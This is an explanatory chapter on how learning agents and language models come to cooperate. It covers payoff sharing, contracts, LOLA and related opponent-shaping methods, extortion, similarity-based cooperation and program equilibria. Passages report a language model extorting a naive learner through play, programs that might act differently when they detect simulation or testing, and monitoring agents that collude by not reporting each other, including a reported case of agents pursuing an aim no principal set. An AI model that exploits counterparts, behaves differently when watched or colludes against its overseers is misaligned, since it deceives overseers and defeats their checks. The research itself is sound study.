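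Agents can also share their payoffs instead of caring about each other's. Suppose each agent gives its opponent a share s of its earnings. Cooperating then lowers an agent's retained earnings by 1 − s and raises what it receives from its opponent by 3s. Cooperation is therefore dominant when s is above 1/4, so each agent can keep almost three quarters of its earnings. Richard Willis and colleagues have studied such minimal transfers, asking how much self-interest a group can retain while still resolving its dilemma.

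A single principal can gain by committing to share its payoff. Suppose Row gives Column 40% of its payoff and Column gives nothing back. Row still defects, but Column now cooperates because it gets 0.4 · 4 = 1.6 from cooperating and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 from defecting. Row keeps 2.4, so both do better than the 1 they get from mutual defection, although Row exploits Column in every round.

Agents can also agree on payments that depend on what happens. Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have studied formal contracts of this kind between learning agents. Suppose Row proposes that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the victim 2. If Column accepts, the payoffs are:

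| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant for both, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect. Column has a good reason to sign, because if it refuses, both defect and get 1. Row cooperates only once the contract is in force, so unlike an agent with a high α, it can't be exploited by an opponent that stays selfish.

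The agent that proposes the contract may take most of the gain. If Row also demanded a fee of 1.9 for signing, Column would still get 1.1, slightly more than without a contract, while Row would get 4.9. The contract needs someone to detect defection and enforce payment, which an outside designer could do. The payments must also be worth something to the principals. If a developer only moves training reward from one agent to another, the agents may cooperate, but a principal whose agent gives up payoff to cooperate gets no compensation.

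Jiachen Yang and colleagues, who introduced Escape Room in 2020, let agents learn how much reward to transfer to each other. In the two-agent version, only one agent has to pull the lever to open the door. If the agent at the door transfers 2 to the one at the lever, it keeps 8 and the other earns 1, whereas without transfers both get 0. But a naive learner that treats the other agent as part of a fixed environment has no reason to start making transfers. Its first transfers lower its own reward immediately and benefit it only after the other agent has learned that pulling the lever earns a reward.

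## Agents that anticipate one another's learning

A learning-aware agent is trained to account for how its behaviour changes what the others learn, so it would have a reason to make those first transfers. Accounting for this effect can also lead agents to cooperate without transfers, contracts or any change to their rewards.

### The LOLA update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LOLA. Suppose each agent's policy has a single adjustable parameter, θ₁ for agent 1 and θ₂ for agent 2, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the opponent's next learning step. The update follows in three steps:

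1. If the opponent's step is small, a first-order expansion gives V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
2. If the opponent is a naive learner with step size η, then Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.
3. The opponent's step therefore depends on θ₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the direction in which agent 1 should move:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains when the opponent's parameter rises, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how much a change in θ₁ alters the opponent's incentive to raise θ₂. The full derivative has another term, because ∂V₁/∂θ₂ also depends on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues drop this term to keep only the part that shapes the opponent's learning. With many parameters, the derivatives become vectors and matrices.

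### Why the extra term favours reciprocity

In the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If Row cooperates with probability x and Column with probability y in a single round, Column's payoff is 1 − y + 3x. Raising y lowers this payoff at the same rate whatever x is, so Row cannot change Column's incentive. The extra term in LOLA's update is therefore zero, and two LOLA agents learn to defect just as naive learners do.

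Repetition changes this, because Row can respond to what Column did. Suppose Row cooperates with probability s if Column cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects, while Column cooperates with probability y in every round. Ignoring discounting, their average payoffs are

V₁ = 1 − sy + 3y and V₂ = 1 − y + 3sy

A naive Row sees that ∂V₁/∂s = −y, so it lowers s. Column's incentive to cooperate is ∂V₂/∂y = 3s − 1, which turns negative once s falls below 1/3, and both agents end up defecting. A LOLA agent in Row's position also counts the effect of s on Column's learning. Its update is

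−y + η · (3 − s) · 3

If s and y are both 1/2, this equals −0.5 + 7.5η, so Row becomes more reciprocal when η is above 1/15. Below that, the immediate gain from defecting is larger than the expected gain from the change in Column.

Foerster and colleagues tested the method on policies with five parameters, the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and the discount factor was 0.96. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Most of the LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In repeated matching pennies, the LOLA agents settled on showing heads half the time instead of cycling.

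These agents could compute exact derivatives from each other's parameters. In the Coin Game, where the policies are neural networks, they had to estimate the derivatives from play. Red and blue coins appear on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's parameters from its moves, which is closer to the situation of competing principals.

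### Two agents that each expect the other to give way

The derivation assumes a naive opponent, so when two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly treats the other as naive. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, study the consequences in simple games, including one in which two players choose numbers x and y and the first gets 2x − (x + y)², the second 2y − (x + y)². Each player benefits from raising its own number, but a large total hurts both. Naive learners settle at x + y = 1, and if they choose equal numbers, each gets 0. A LOLA agent raises its number because it expects the other to respond by lowering its own. When both do this with a step size of 0.1, the total settles at about 1.31 and each gets about −0.41, again with equal numbers.

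An obvious fix is to have each agent assume a more sophisticated opponent. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that it faces a first-order one, a third-order agent assumes that it faces a second-order one, and so on. If the updates converge as the order rises, the agents' assumptions about each other are correct in the limit, but convergence isn't guaranteed. In the game above, with a step size of 1 and numbers that sum to 1, a naive learner leaves its number unchanged, while first-, second- and third-order LOLA agents raise theirs by 4, 12 and 28.

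Willi and colleagues' method, COLA, solves for the consistent updates directly. It trains two neural networks, one per agent, to output learning steps that are each correct given the other. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a step size of 1, the agents earned close to the best possible total by playing a noisy version of tit-for-tat. With a step size of 0.03, every method tested ended in mutual defection, so here too cooperation depended on agents looking far enough ahead.

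Willi and colleagues prove that consistent updates can also push players away from a stable fixed point, although many researchers had blamed LOLA's overconfidence on its inconsistency. An agent can therefore predict the other's learning correctly and still press too hard for an advantage. They also found that consistency helped in some games. In Chicken with a large step size, both players crashed when they used a first-order approximation of LOLA, while COLA agents swerved.

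Other repairs avoid modelling the opponent's learning step. Chris Lu and colleagues' Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS (2022), treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. The shaping agent repeatedly chooses a policy, plays an episode and lets the opponent update, aiming to maximise its total reward over many updates. It needs no derivatives of the opponent's learning rule, and it can accept losses now for a benefit several updates later. LOLA cannot do this because it looks only one update ahead.

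### Advantage alignment

LOLA's computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Advantage alignment, by Juan Duque and colleagues, is much cheaper. Its main ingredient is the advantage, the amount by which the actions just taken raise an agent's expected return above its average from that state. Write Aₜ¹ and Aₜ² for the two agents' advantages at step t. An ordinary policy-gradient method reinforces agent 1's action in proportion to Aₜ¹. As *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* sets out the method, advantage alignment replaces this with

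Aₜ¹ + β · δ · Aₜ² · Σ δᵗ⁻ᵏ · Aₖ¹, summed over earlier steps k < t

where β sets the strength of the extra term. If agent 1 has recently done well, the term reinforces actions that help agent 2, and if it has done badly, actions that hurt agent 2.

Suppose two agents start by choosing at random in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, so that each averages 2 per round. Compared with that average, Row's cooperation costs it 0.5 and gives Column 1.5. With β = 1 and δ = 0.9, the average reinforcement for cooperating in the second round is:

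| First round | Row's advantage in that round | Naive learner | Advantage alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | −0.5 | 0.72 |
| Only Row cooperates | −2 | −0.5 | −2.93 |
| Only Row defects | 2 | −0.5 | 1.93 |
| Both defect | −1 | −0.5 | −1.72 |

The naive learner becomes less cooperative after every outcome. Advantage alignment makes Row more cooperative after the two outcomes in which Column cooperated and less cooperative after the other two, which moves Row towards tit-for-tat.

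The formula contains the opponent's advantages, so whoever runs the training must see both agents' rewards, though the finished agent does not need them. One developer can therefore train an agent this way against copies of itself, but competing developers would have to share information or estimate each other's rewards.

### Extortion

Learning-aware agents can also exploit an opponent's learning. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can keep its gain over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

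With the matrix used here, the rule from the LOLA example does this if s lies between 1/3 and 1. Row cooperates s times as often as Column in the long run, so the ratio of Row's gain to Column's is (3 − s)/(3s − 1). At s = 0.6, Row gains three times as much. The average payoffs if Column always cooperates are:

| Row's s | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 3 | 3 |
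| 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Each time Column cooperates, it loses 1 and gains 3s on average in return, so it does best by cooperating every time, even at s = 0.4. A naive learner that keeps improving its own payoff will therefore learn to accept extortion. Row can get almost 3.67 this way. If s falls below 1/3, Column does better by defecting.

Extortion fails when both agents use it and neither changes its strategy. If each cooperates only 60% as often as the other, both soon stop cooperating and each receives a payoff of 1.

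### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues argued in 2025 that extortion nevertheless explains how self-interested learners come to cooperate. Their account has three steps:

1. The best way to treat a naive learner is to extort it, so an agent that trains against naive learners moves away from constant defection.
2. When two such agents meet, each one's attempt to shape the other teaches it to cooperate more.
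3. Training therefore needs a mixed population, with naive learners to make extortion worth learning and learning-aware agents to turn extortion into cooperation.

The second step is surprising, but the same arithmetic explains it. Each agent is now extorting the other, and an extortioner has to make cooperation profitable for its victim. Suppose both agents use s = 0.6, with a discount factor of 0.9, and Column has just cooperated. If Row cooperates in return, it loses 1 now and raises the chance that Column cooperates next round by 0.6, which is worth 0.9 · 0.6 · 3 = 1.62. Row therefore gains by raising its own s. Column likewise gains by raising its s, and if both continue, they arrive at tit-for-tat.

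### Learning within a single game

Meulemans and colleagues distinguish naive learners, which update often, from learning-aware agents, which update slowly. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of agent can fill both roles. Their agents are sequence models that read the whole history of a game before each move, so they can adapt to an opponent during a game without changing their parameters, which training updates between games.

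Each game was a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players received 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector received 2 and the cooperator −1. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, and it was not told which kind of opponent it had. The fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

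The researchers trained agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with Predictive Policy Improvement, which trains a model to predict the whole course of a game and then favours the actions that do well in its predictions. Under both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other, on average over 10 random seeds.

The agents learned to defect when Weis and colleagues removed either their uncertainty about the opponent or the variety of opponents in training. In the first test, the agents knew from the start which fixed strategy they faced, or that they faced another learner. In the second, they trained only against another learner. In both cases, an agent has little reason to work out during the game how its opponent behaves. If it doesn't adapt during the game, the opponent can't influence how it adapts, and training leads to the same result as for ordinary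 naive learners.

Weis and colleagues also tested the steps separately. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify each one and move to a best response within the game. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When they trained two extortioners against each other, both became more cooperative, first within games and then across training.

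The last step was less reliable with A2C, where some pairs moved towards cooperation and later fell back to defection. Another limitation is that the games have a fixed length of 100 rounds. Agents should defect throughout such a game, by the same backward reasoning that rules out grim trigger when players know the last round. Weis and colleagues think 100 rounds is enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent might count the rounds.

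### Shaping language models

Language models adapt to what they read, and developers can also train them on their interactions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one model can steer another's training through play alone. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. One copy, the naive learner, updated its parameters after each episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, so it could observe the effects of the naive learner's updates.

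Two naive learners ended at mutual defection and got 1 each per round. Against a shaper, the naive learner ended with 0.10 per round and the shaper with 3.96. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the naive learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. The result was similar when the naive learner started by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving a naive learner a count of the outcomes within the current episode did not produce the effect, so extra information alone does not explain it.

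No fixed extortion strategy could earn a payoff of 3.96 from an opponent that responds well. The victim would have earned at least 1 by always defecting, and a no-regret learner would eventually have done at least that well. One possible explanation is that the victim had almost stopped trying defection by the time cooperation stopped benefiting it, much as the pricing agents missed profitable undercuts.

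Shaping also helped both sides in a Stag Hunt. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on the safe but worse equilibrium. Naive learners paired with each other averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and a naive learner each got 3.96. The shaper did not need to value its partner's reward, because the outcome it preferred was also best for the partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues obtained mutual cooperation only by changing the shaper's reward for that outcome to 6.

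*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports cooperation without such a change. The researchers trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning and then with advantage alignment, in a disguised Prisoner's Dilemma and two bargaining games. In one bargaining game, two agents divide hats, books and balls, whose values to each agent change every round. If the agents ask for more of an item than there is, each receives a share proportional to its request.

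Suppose there are ten hats and ten books. A hat is worth 10 to Row and 1 to Column, and a book is worth 1 to Row and 10 to Column. If each agent asks only for the items it values more, each gets 100. If both ask for everything, each gets five of each item, worth 55. If only Row asks for everything, Row gets 105 and Column gets 50. This game is therefore another Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other bargaining game, the agents divide coins whose value to each agent depends on a private hand, and they exchange messages before making their requests.

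The models started out fairly cooperative, but ordinary training made them greedy in all three games. The greedy models could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model that OpenAI released in 2025, when it ran with little reasoning. Models trained with advantage alignment cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. When the researchers froze one of these models and trained a naive learner against it, the learner found no way to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. During training, each model also met earlier versions of itself, which kept it from adapting only to its latest partner.

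### When the learning rule is the strategy

A naive learner improves its payoff at every step and can still end up with 0.10. A principal should therefore judge a learning rule by the results of the whole process, including how opponents respond to it. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a solution concept for this in 2003, the efficient learning equilibrium, in which neither side has an incentive to abandon its learning rule. Write Uᵢ(L₁, L₂) for principal i's payoff when the agents use learning rules L₁ and L₂. The no-deviation condition for principal 1 is

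U₁(L₁, L₂) ≥ U₁(L, L₂) for every alternative rule L

and principal 2's condition has the same form. According to Foerster and colleagues, Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm needs to compute and list all of a game's Nash equilibria, which is rarely possible in large games.

Foerster and colleagues' own results can fill in a small game between learning rules, with average payoffs per round in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

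| | Column uses naive learning | Column uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Row uses naive learning** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **Row uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA is dominant, and two LOLA agents each do better than two naive learners. Against a LOLA agent, switching from LOLA to second-order LOLA lowers an agent's payoff from −1.04 to −1.17. But these experiments cover only three rules, and the condition must hold against every alternative. Foerster and colleagues expect that a more thorough search could find ways to exploit LOLA. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that M-FOS has since outperformed LOLA-based agents in this game.

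The ShapeLLM results rule out some other combinations as learning equilibria. Two naive learners are not in equilibrium, because either principal could switch to a shaper and get 3.96 instead of 1. A shaper and a naive learner are not in equilibrium either, because the naive learner's principal could do better by switching to an agent that always defects and never learns. Two agents that always defect and never learn are in equilibrium, and each principal gets 1. As in the folk theorem, there are both good and bad equilibria, so principals still have to coordinate on a good one.

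The definition also depends on which payoffs count. If the principals care only about the policies that training finally produces, an agent's losses while it teaches its opponent don't matter, even if they are heavy. If the agents learn while deployed, those losses count. Weis and colleagues instead describe the resting points of their second training method by how accurate each agent's predictions are. The agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium if their predictions are perfect for the play that occurs, even if their predictions about moves that nobody makes are wrong.

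### Beyond two players and small matrices

The Coin Game and the bargaining games show that reciprocity can emerge when cooperation takes several moves or a conversation. The evidence for language models is still narrow, because Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model that answered with a single token in two-action games. All these experiments had two players at a time, and Willi and colleagues leave larger groups to future work.

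Larger groups could weaken shaping considerably. Suppose Column plays ten partners equally often and learns a single rate of cooperation for all of them. If only Row plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, cooperating lowers Column's payoff by 1 each time but brings back 3 only a tenth of the time, so Column learns to defect. Row can't change that alone, because Column would learn to cooperate only if more than a third of its partners reciprocated. But if Column adapts within each game, as Weis and colleagues' agents do, it can learn to cooperate with Row and defect against the other nine.

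## Copies, shared models and agents that read each other's code

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. This test makes sense for two people who decide separately, but it is harder to apply when two principals deploy the same model. Suppose both agents run on identical weights, receive the same prompt and always give the most probable answer. They then perform the same computation, so if one cooperates, the other does too. Neither can deviate alone, and the two cells of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which only one agent defects cannot occur.

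Exact copies are rare in practice, because agents usually have different instructions and sample their answers at random. But *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found similar errors and strategic choices even in models from different developers. An agent may therefore have good reason to expect another agent to decide as it does.

### Cooperating with a copy

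An agent that faces a copy of itself can reason that if it cooperates, the copy will too, and it will get 3. If it defects, the copy will too, and it will get 1, so it should cooperate. Evidential decision theory endorses this argument because it judges an action by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent takes that action.

In causal decision theory, the value of an action depends only on its effects. On this view, one agent's cooperation does not cause the other's, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the copy does, so the standard analysis still holds. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that philosophers have disagreed about such cases since Robert Nozick described the conflict in 1969.

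A developer who chooses one policy for both copies can ignore the dispute, because the choice is between payoffs of 3 and 1. Two principals who can each replace their own agent still face the ordinary game, because a replacement doesn't have to behave like the original.

For agents that are similar but not identical, Kundu and colleagues propose a solution concept that lies between these cases. Let b be the probability that the other agent would make the same change of strategy. In a symmetric two-player game, a shared strategy s is a b-similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

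u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s)

The second argument on the right means that the other agent switches to s′ with probability b and otherwise keeps s. At b = 0 this is the Nash condition. At b = 1 it compares only outcomes in which both agents use the same strategy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1 and expects to gain 3b from the other agent's switch. The only b-similarity equilibrium is therefore mutual cooperation when b is above 1/3 and mutual defection when b is below 1/3. An agent that reasons causally will defect at any b, so Kundu and colleagues offer the concept to describe how some models decide and leave open whether an ideally rational agent would decide that way.

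### Learning rules and copies

A trained agent's behaviour towards a copy depends on how it learned. Suppose two copies share a policy that cooperates with probability p, but each draws its action separately. Cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 1 + 3p, so a learner that compares the average payoffs of the two actions will learn to defect. A method that scores whole policies by playing each one against its own copy will raise p until the copies always cooperate, because the average payoff is 1 + 2p. If the copies also share their random draws, cooperating always earns 3 and defecting always earns 1, so the first learner will also learn to cooperate.

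Conitzer and Oesterheld cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that softmax Q-learners, which choose actions at random but favour those with higher estimated values, behave more like causal reasoners. They also list several learning methods that lead to evidential behaviour. They find little guidance in the philosophical literature on how to build an agent that cooperates with near-copies in complex or asymmetric situations.

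### Similarity-based cooperation

Principals can use similarity without taking a side in the philosophical dispute. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study a game in which each principal submits a policy, and each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are. Choosing which policy to submit is an ordinary game between the principals, so Nash equilibrium applies to their choices.

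In the simplest version, principal i chooses a threshold θᵢ. Its agent sees one number, |θ₁ − θ₂| plus noise, and cooperates if that number is at most θᵢ. The noise is drawn separately for each agent, uniformly between 0 and 1.

If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and each gets 3. Suppose Row's principal lowers its threshold to 1 − x, with x no larger than 1/2. The policies now differ by x, so Row cooperates with probability 1 − 2x and Column with probability 1 − x. Row gains 2x by cooperating less but loses 3x because Column also cooperates less, so Row's payoff falls to 3 − x. Raising the threshold by x does not help either, since Row already always cooperates and Column would cooperate less. Setting both thresholds to 1 is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

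The general condition covers any Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets G if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets G + 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If G is at least 2, a pair of thresholds is an equilibrium exactly when both are 0 or less, or when they are equal and between 0 and 1. With thresholds of 0 or less, both agents always defect. With both thresholds at 1/2, each agent cooperates half the time and gets 2 on average in the matrix used here, where G = 3.

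Other measures of difference can support almost any outcome the folk theorem allows, including lopsided ones. But Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that if the measure treats the players symmetrically, rates copies as most similar and meets one further condition, the best equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players the same payoff. This removes part of the equilibrium selection problem that repeated games have.

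They also tested whether neural networks can find such equilibria. In their game, each network had to learn a complicated function to cooperate. Mutual cooperation gave each network a payoff of −1, and mutual defection gave each −5. They trained the two networks in turns, each to do as well as possible against the other's current policy. All 26 pairs that started from random parameters failed to cooperate and generally ended in mutual defection. They then pretrained other networks to do well against both copies of themselves and randomly generated opponents. Of the 28 pretrained pairs, 26 settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

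Ordinary training fails here because cooperating only with similar policies benefits an agent only if its opponent already does the same. Pretraining supplies that starting point, and the networks cooperated almost fully at first, but they quickly unlearned part of that cooperation.

### Language models and similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. Each setting had only ten trials, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

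In their written reasoning, the models usually cited their own payoffs and rarely the total for both players, so most of them seem to have cooperated because they thought it was in their interest. Whether cooperating was in their interest depends on what the score measured. When the researchers said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the meaningless score was 100%. Anyone who can show such a model a made-up score could get it to cooperate and then exploit it.

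Letting the models judge similarity themselves did not solve this problem. After reading another model's answers and reasoning on a very hard exam, they rated that model as much more similar to themselves than its answers were to theirs.

### Subjective embedded equilibrium

An agent can also form its own beliefs about how others' choices relate to its own. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, model agents that predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Write ρᵢ for agent i's predictions about joint play, and ρᵢ(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) for what it expects the others to do given that it takes action aᵢ. In a single round, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium if each of them meets two conditions:

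1. Best response: every action that the agent takes maximises Σ ρᵢ(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summed over a₋ᵢ.
2. Uncontradicted beliefs: ρᵢ gives each joint action the same probability as actual play does.

Longer games have the same two conditions, with policies in place of actions and whole histories in place of joint actions.

To check the first condition, an agent needs a belief about what would happen if it took an action it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues define this belief as a limit. Suppose both agents predict mutual cooperation with probability 1 − η and mutual defection with probability η, and let η shrink towards 0. For any η above 0, each agent believes the other will cooperate if it cooperates and defect if it defects, so it expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both cooperate, as both predicted, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

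Row never defects, so it never tests its belief about what Column would do if Row defected. If Column would have cooperated anyway, Row could have got 4 by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also define an embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents evaluate deviations using the same given account of how their policies depend on each other. If that account treats the agents as copies, mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not a correlated equilibrium, because under that concept an agent that ignores its recommendation expects the other agent to keep following its own.

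An agent's beliefs are decoupled if it expects the same behavior from the others whatever it does, so that ρᵢ(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) = ρᵢ(a₋ᵢ). The two conditions then define a subjective Nash equilibrium, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with decoupled beliefs always expects a payoff 1 higher from defecting, so it defects. Kalai and Lehrer showed that in repeated games where everyone sees all past moves, every subjective Nash equilibrium produces the same play as some Nash equilibrium.

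### What convergence requires

Meulemans and colleagues prove that learning agents can reach an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. The agents play the same game forever, see every past action, know their own payoffs and always choose the best policy given their predictions. The proof also requires two things of their initial beliefs:

- A grain of truth: each agent gives some positive probability to the way that all the agents, including itself, will actually behave.
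- A grain of uncertainty: no agent completely rules out any of its own actions in advance.

For any chosen level of accuracy, there is then a time after which the agents' predictions are very likely to be at least that accurate, and their policies are best responses to those predictions.

The first requirement is hard to meet. If one agent starts to consider the other's actual policy, its best response may change to one the other has never considered. Meulemans and colleagues construct beliefs that avoid this circularity, but for idealised agents that consider every computable world. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about what neural networks with limited training will do.

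It also leaves open which equilibrium the agents reach. Meulemans and colleagues give an example in which this depends on how likely the agents initially think it is that they are copies. Suppose two identical agents care only about the current round. With the payoffs used here, each cooperates only if it thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that the other is its copy. Each starts with an estimate of 5% and assumes that, if the other is not its copy, the other's policy was drawn independently from a known range. Both therefore defect at first. Copies always make the same move but strangers may not, so every round of mutual defection raises each agent's estimate. Once fewer than about 10.5% of the policies in the range would have defected in every round so far, the estimate passes 1/3 and both agents cooperate from then on. If more than 10.5% of the policies would defect forever, the agents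 never start to cooperate.

### Program equilibrium

Agents that can read each other's source code have less need to guess what the others will do. In a program game, each principal submits a program that reads the other program before choosing an action. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither principal gains by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, which others had described before him, both principals submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Each principal gets 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the one who switched gets at most 1.

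This equilibrium is fragile because an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make two programs different. If two principals both want to cooperate but write their programs separately, the programs will probably both defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study more flexible programs, including one that cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two such programs play each other, both find the proof and cooperate if the maximum is high enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. No opponent can exploit them as long as the proof system proves only true statements. The method may not work for today's AI agents. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that proving anything about the output of a large neural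 network may be impossible.

Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot (2019) runs its opponent's program instead of proving things about it. With probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates what the opponent's program would do against it and copies that action. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends with probability ε at every step. With ε = 1%, the chain contains 100 runs on average. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies the result, so both programs cooperate.

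To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose Column's principal submits the FairBot and Row's principal submits any program, which cooperates against it with probability p:

1. Column cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, because it cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulated Row.
2. Row's payoff is 1 − p + 3[ε + (1 − ε)p], because cooperating costs Row 1 and Column's cooperation is worth 3 to it.
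3. This simplifies to 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is at most 2/3, the payoff never falls as p rises, so Row's highest payoff is 3, at p = 1. A FairBot also gets 3 against another FairBot, so two FairBots are in equilibrium. A program that always defects gets 1 + 3ε, which is only 1.03 at ε = 1% but exceeds 3 when ε is above 2/3.

Grim trigger needed a discount factor of at least 1/3 in the same matrix. The probability that a FairBot runs another simulation, 1 − ε, must also be at least 1/3. Oesterheld proved a general correspondence between games played by such programs and repeated games.

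The derivation assumes that Row's program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A program that could tell the difference would cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game, for a payoff of 4 whenever Column copies its simulated move. This is a serious concern for AI agents, which may notice signs that they are in a test. Cooperation can also be hard to learn. In Adrian Hutter's 2020 experiments, agents that could adjust a few parameters of programs like FairBot learned to cooperate under LOLA but not under best-response learning.

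Program games also have a folk theorem, so they share the problem of equilibrium selection. Agents rarely have full access to each other's code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues study programs that receive only partial information about each other in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged under selection. Visible preferences can have a similar effect.

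They regard this partly as a danger. If developers have AI agents check on one another, cooperation between two agents may mean that neither reports the other. According to Duclaux and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents from one developer had cooperated on an aim that no principal had set.

### Language models that write programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models understand strategic code well enough to play program games. They gave models 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and strategy names removed, and 84% of the time with all other names also replaced by meaningless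 strings. These are 2025 models, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each pair did this ten times, and each agent saw the other's previous program before writing its next one. The prompts told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation in which more successful types became more common, both the honest and the deceptive types could be stable. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over.

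How much reading the code contributed is unclear, because the programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first of the ten contests. Later they relied mainly on the history of play, often using variants of tit-for-tat, which needs no access to code. The evolutionary simulation compared only three types of agent, whereas a program equilibrium requires that no player can gain by switching to any other program.

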